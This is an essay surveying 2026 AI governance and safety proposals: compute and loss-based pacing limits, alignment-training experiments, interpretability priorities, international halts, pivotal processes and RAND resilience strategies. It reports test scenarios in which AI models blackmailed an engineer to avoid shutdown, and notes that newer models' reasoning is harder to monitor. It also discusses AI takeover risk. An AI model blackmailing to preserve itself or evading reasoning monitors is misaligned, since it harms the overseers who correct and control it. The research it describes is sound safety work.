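In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that accounts for better algorithms. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree on a series of levels, and no company would pass a level until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its loss figures. He agreed that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as its makers want.

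That omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. If companies agreed to limit loss, they would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in those years.

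Governments could instead limit the computing power that companies spend on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

Here *L* is research labor, by people or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If AI quadruples the labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. To cancel that gain, a regulator would have to cut the computing power for experiments by about 82%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more computing power to make use of its extra labor, and that AI itself therefore caused less than half of the recent acceleration, rather than the 80% METR guessed. If so, limits on research computing would have more effect than they would if METR's guess were right.

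*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a detailed proposal of this kind. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check these disclosures. The companies would then move most of their research capacity to serving customers and studying safety. In one illustration, research that makes AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would continue at about 58% of its earlier speed if research labor stayed the same, and at about 30% if it shrank in proportion, as it might when the researchers are AIs running on the same chips.

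This lever depends on good auditing. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

Someone also has to decide which research makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel dangerous work as safe. The simplest rule would restrict everything an AI company does, but that would also take computing power away from safety research.

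### One method of alignment

A method that reliably gave AI good aims would have a large effect, since developers could use it for every later system. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far one kind of training carries over to another. Anthropic had found that in fictional scenarios AI models sometimes did serious wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models could not have learned about them during that stage.

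Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the stories also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such stories brought it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well as the stories with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on stories like the test, almost never committed blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

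Most of the difference came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice before training to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%, which suggests that a small change in the right place can have a large effect.

Training a model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, also cut blackmail, from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that documents, examples of good answers and reinforcement learning each contribute. Their results are good evidence for teaching models reasons as well as behavior, but the tests used models that Anthropic has since surpassed, and nobody knows whether the same training would be enough for a far more capable AI.

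Another hope was that interpretability research would let people read a model's aims directly from its internal workings. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked toward a full understanding of neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted substantially toward work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A complete understanding might still be decisive, but two of the leading teams no longer make it their main goal.

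Part of Lindsey's reason is that several safeguards depend on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers often read to catch misbehavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, these safeguards will all get worse at the same time. Tools that look inside the model would then be especially valuable, because they might still work.

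### An international halt

A halt to the most dangerous AI development would be the largest single intervention. The case for a halt has become stronger as companies have begun to call for "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the field to agree on common limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies use their computing power.

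However, voluntary slowing may not be enough. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on companies' computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration by about a year. They think this would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to negotiate more lasting limits on countries, such as Plan A or Plan S, an international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

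*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues, against a common objection, that the United States can slow down without losing to China, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, more computing power means more research labor. By Greenblatt's formula, nine times the computing power makes progress 2.7 times as fast if both sides have the same amount of labor, and nine times as fast if labor grows in proportion to computing power.

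Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. If five American companies split their country's supply equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls still working. If they failed, a pause might give up a research lead that the United States could no longer make up for with more chips.

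Another objection is that a halt could make the transition less gradual. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the reasoning behind OpenAI's early strategy, though its two authors do not fully accept it. If governments stop large training runs while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up. If the supply doubled every year, developers would have eight times as much after a three-year halt as before, and could suddenly train much larger models. Larsen and Dean's plan keeps the chips in use, but a company that went back from 20% to 66% would still more than triple its research capacity at once.

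One reader of the essay suggested limiting chip production instead, because it depends on a fragile supply chain spanning several countries, a few of which could slow everyone down. That would prevent most of the buildup, but it would also restrict chips for hospitals, banks and other users.

The essay also argues that a month of safety research is worth more once powerful AI exists to study. Another reader guessed that a pause would add six months now but lose three months later. On those numbers, a pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. The reader who had suggested limiting chip production guessed that a later month was worth ten times as much for alignment research. But these guesses date from when AI was much weaker. By late 2026, researchers could study models that carry out long tasks and help build their successors, so a pause now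 would add some of the months that the essay considers more valuable.

The companies' motives are another difficulty. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call for pacing may be sincere but would also help the leading laboratories, which need time to deal with problems their own rapid progress has created. Pacing could still be a good idea, but the laboratories' interest in it is a reason for outsiders to set the limits.

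### Many acts by many institutions

Critch objected to pivotal acts because merely planning one would make rivals more afraid and more reckless. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that many people and institutions could still bring about a large change of course together, through what he called a pivotal process.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become far more secure and a network of devices could send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running an AI out of human control. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several countries and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. Critch thought a process would be safer because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier because no one group would alarm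 everyone else. He admitted that a process would require solving many coordination problems, and he did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the authority would remain friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

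Another reader thought the pulse devices would in effect be missiles, and asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and believed it had found a dangerous AI in China or Russia. A false alarm could then start a war. A different reader argued that software able to recognize a dangerous AI would have to be so complex that a superhuman hacker could probably break into it.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against this example but does not rule out every pivotal process. For example, countries could agree to inspect large data centers without being able to destroy one another's computers. But dividing the work among many institutions does not make the result less powerful. Whoever can shut down any computer in the world has a great deal of control over the world, even if 40 governments helped build the system.

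A process with many participants may still depend on a few. If 20 governments must all cooperate and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance of success is 12%. If only three countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry must cooperate, each with the same independent 90% chance, it is 73%. The best pivotal process might therefore run through a chokepoint. Critch's proposal still needs a point of leverage, though it changes who uses it and how gradually.

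### Preparing to ride out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for RAND, that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each country expects the first to reach it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering new weapons that use AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. An enemy would then have less to gain from attacking, and American leaders would keep more options whatever course AI took.

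The strategy draws on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. Missiles on submarines, for example, let a country strike back even after a surprise attack, so its enemy gained little by attacking first. AI-enabled weapons could be harder to plan for if they change every few months.

Rideout has the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict which country will lead or how fast AI will improve, but it depends on defenses keeping up. If one country's AI improved so quickly that others could not understand its weapons in time, the ability to survive an attack and retaliate would matter more than everything else in the plan. A country would also have to build those defenses before it needed them, so the strategy has an early deadline of its own. Defenses against a rival's weapons would not necessarily protect a country from its own AI.

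Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive over time. Jackson expects accidents with AI to happen repeatedly, as they do with other complex technologies, and argues that countries will compete over what remains of AI's benefits after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI lets two equally rich economies grow by 5% a year, but accidents reduce growth by one percentage point in one and three in the other. After about 36 years, the country with the milder accidents would be twice as rich as the other, even if it had never been ahead in AI.
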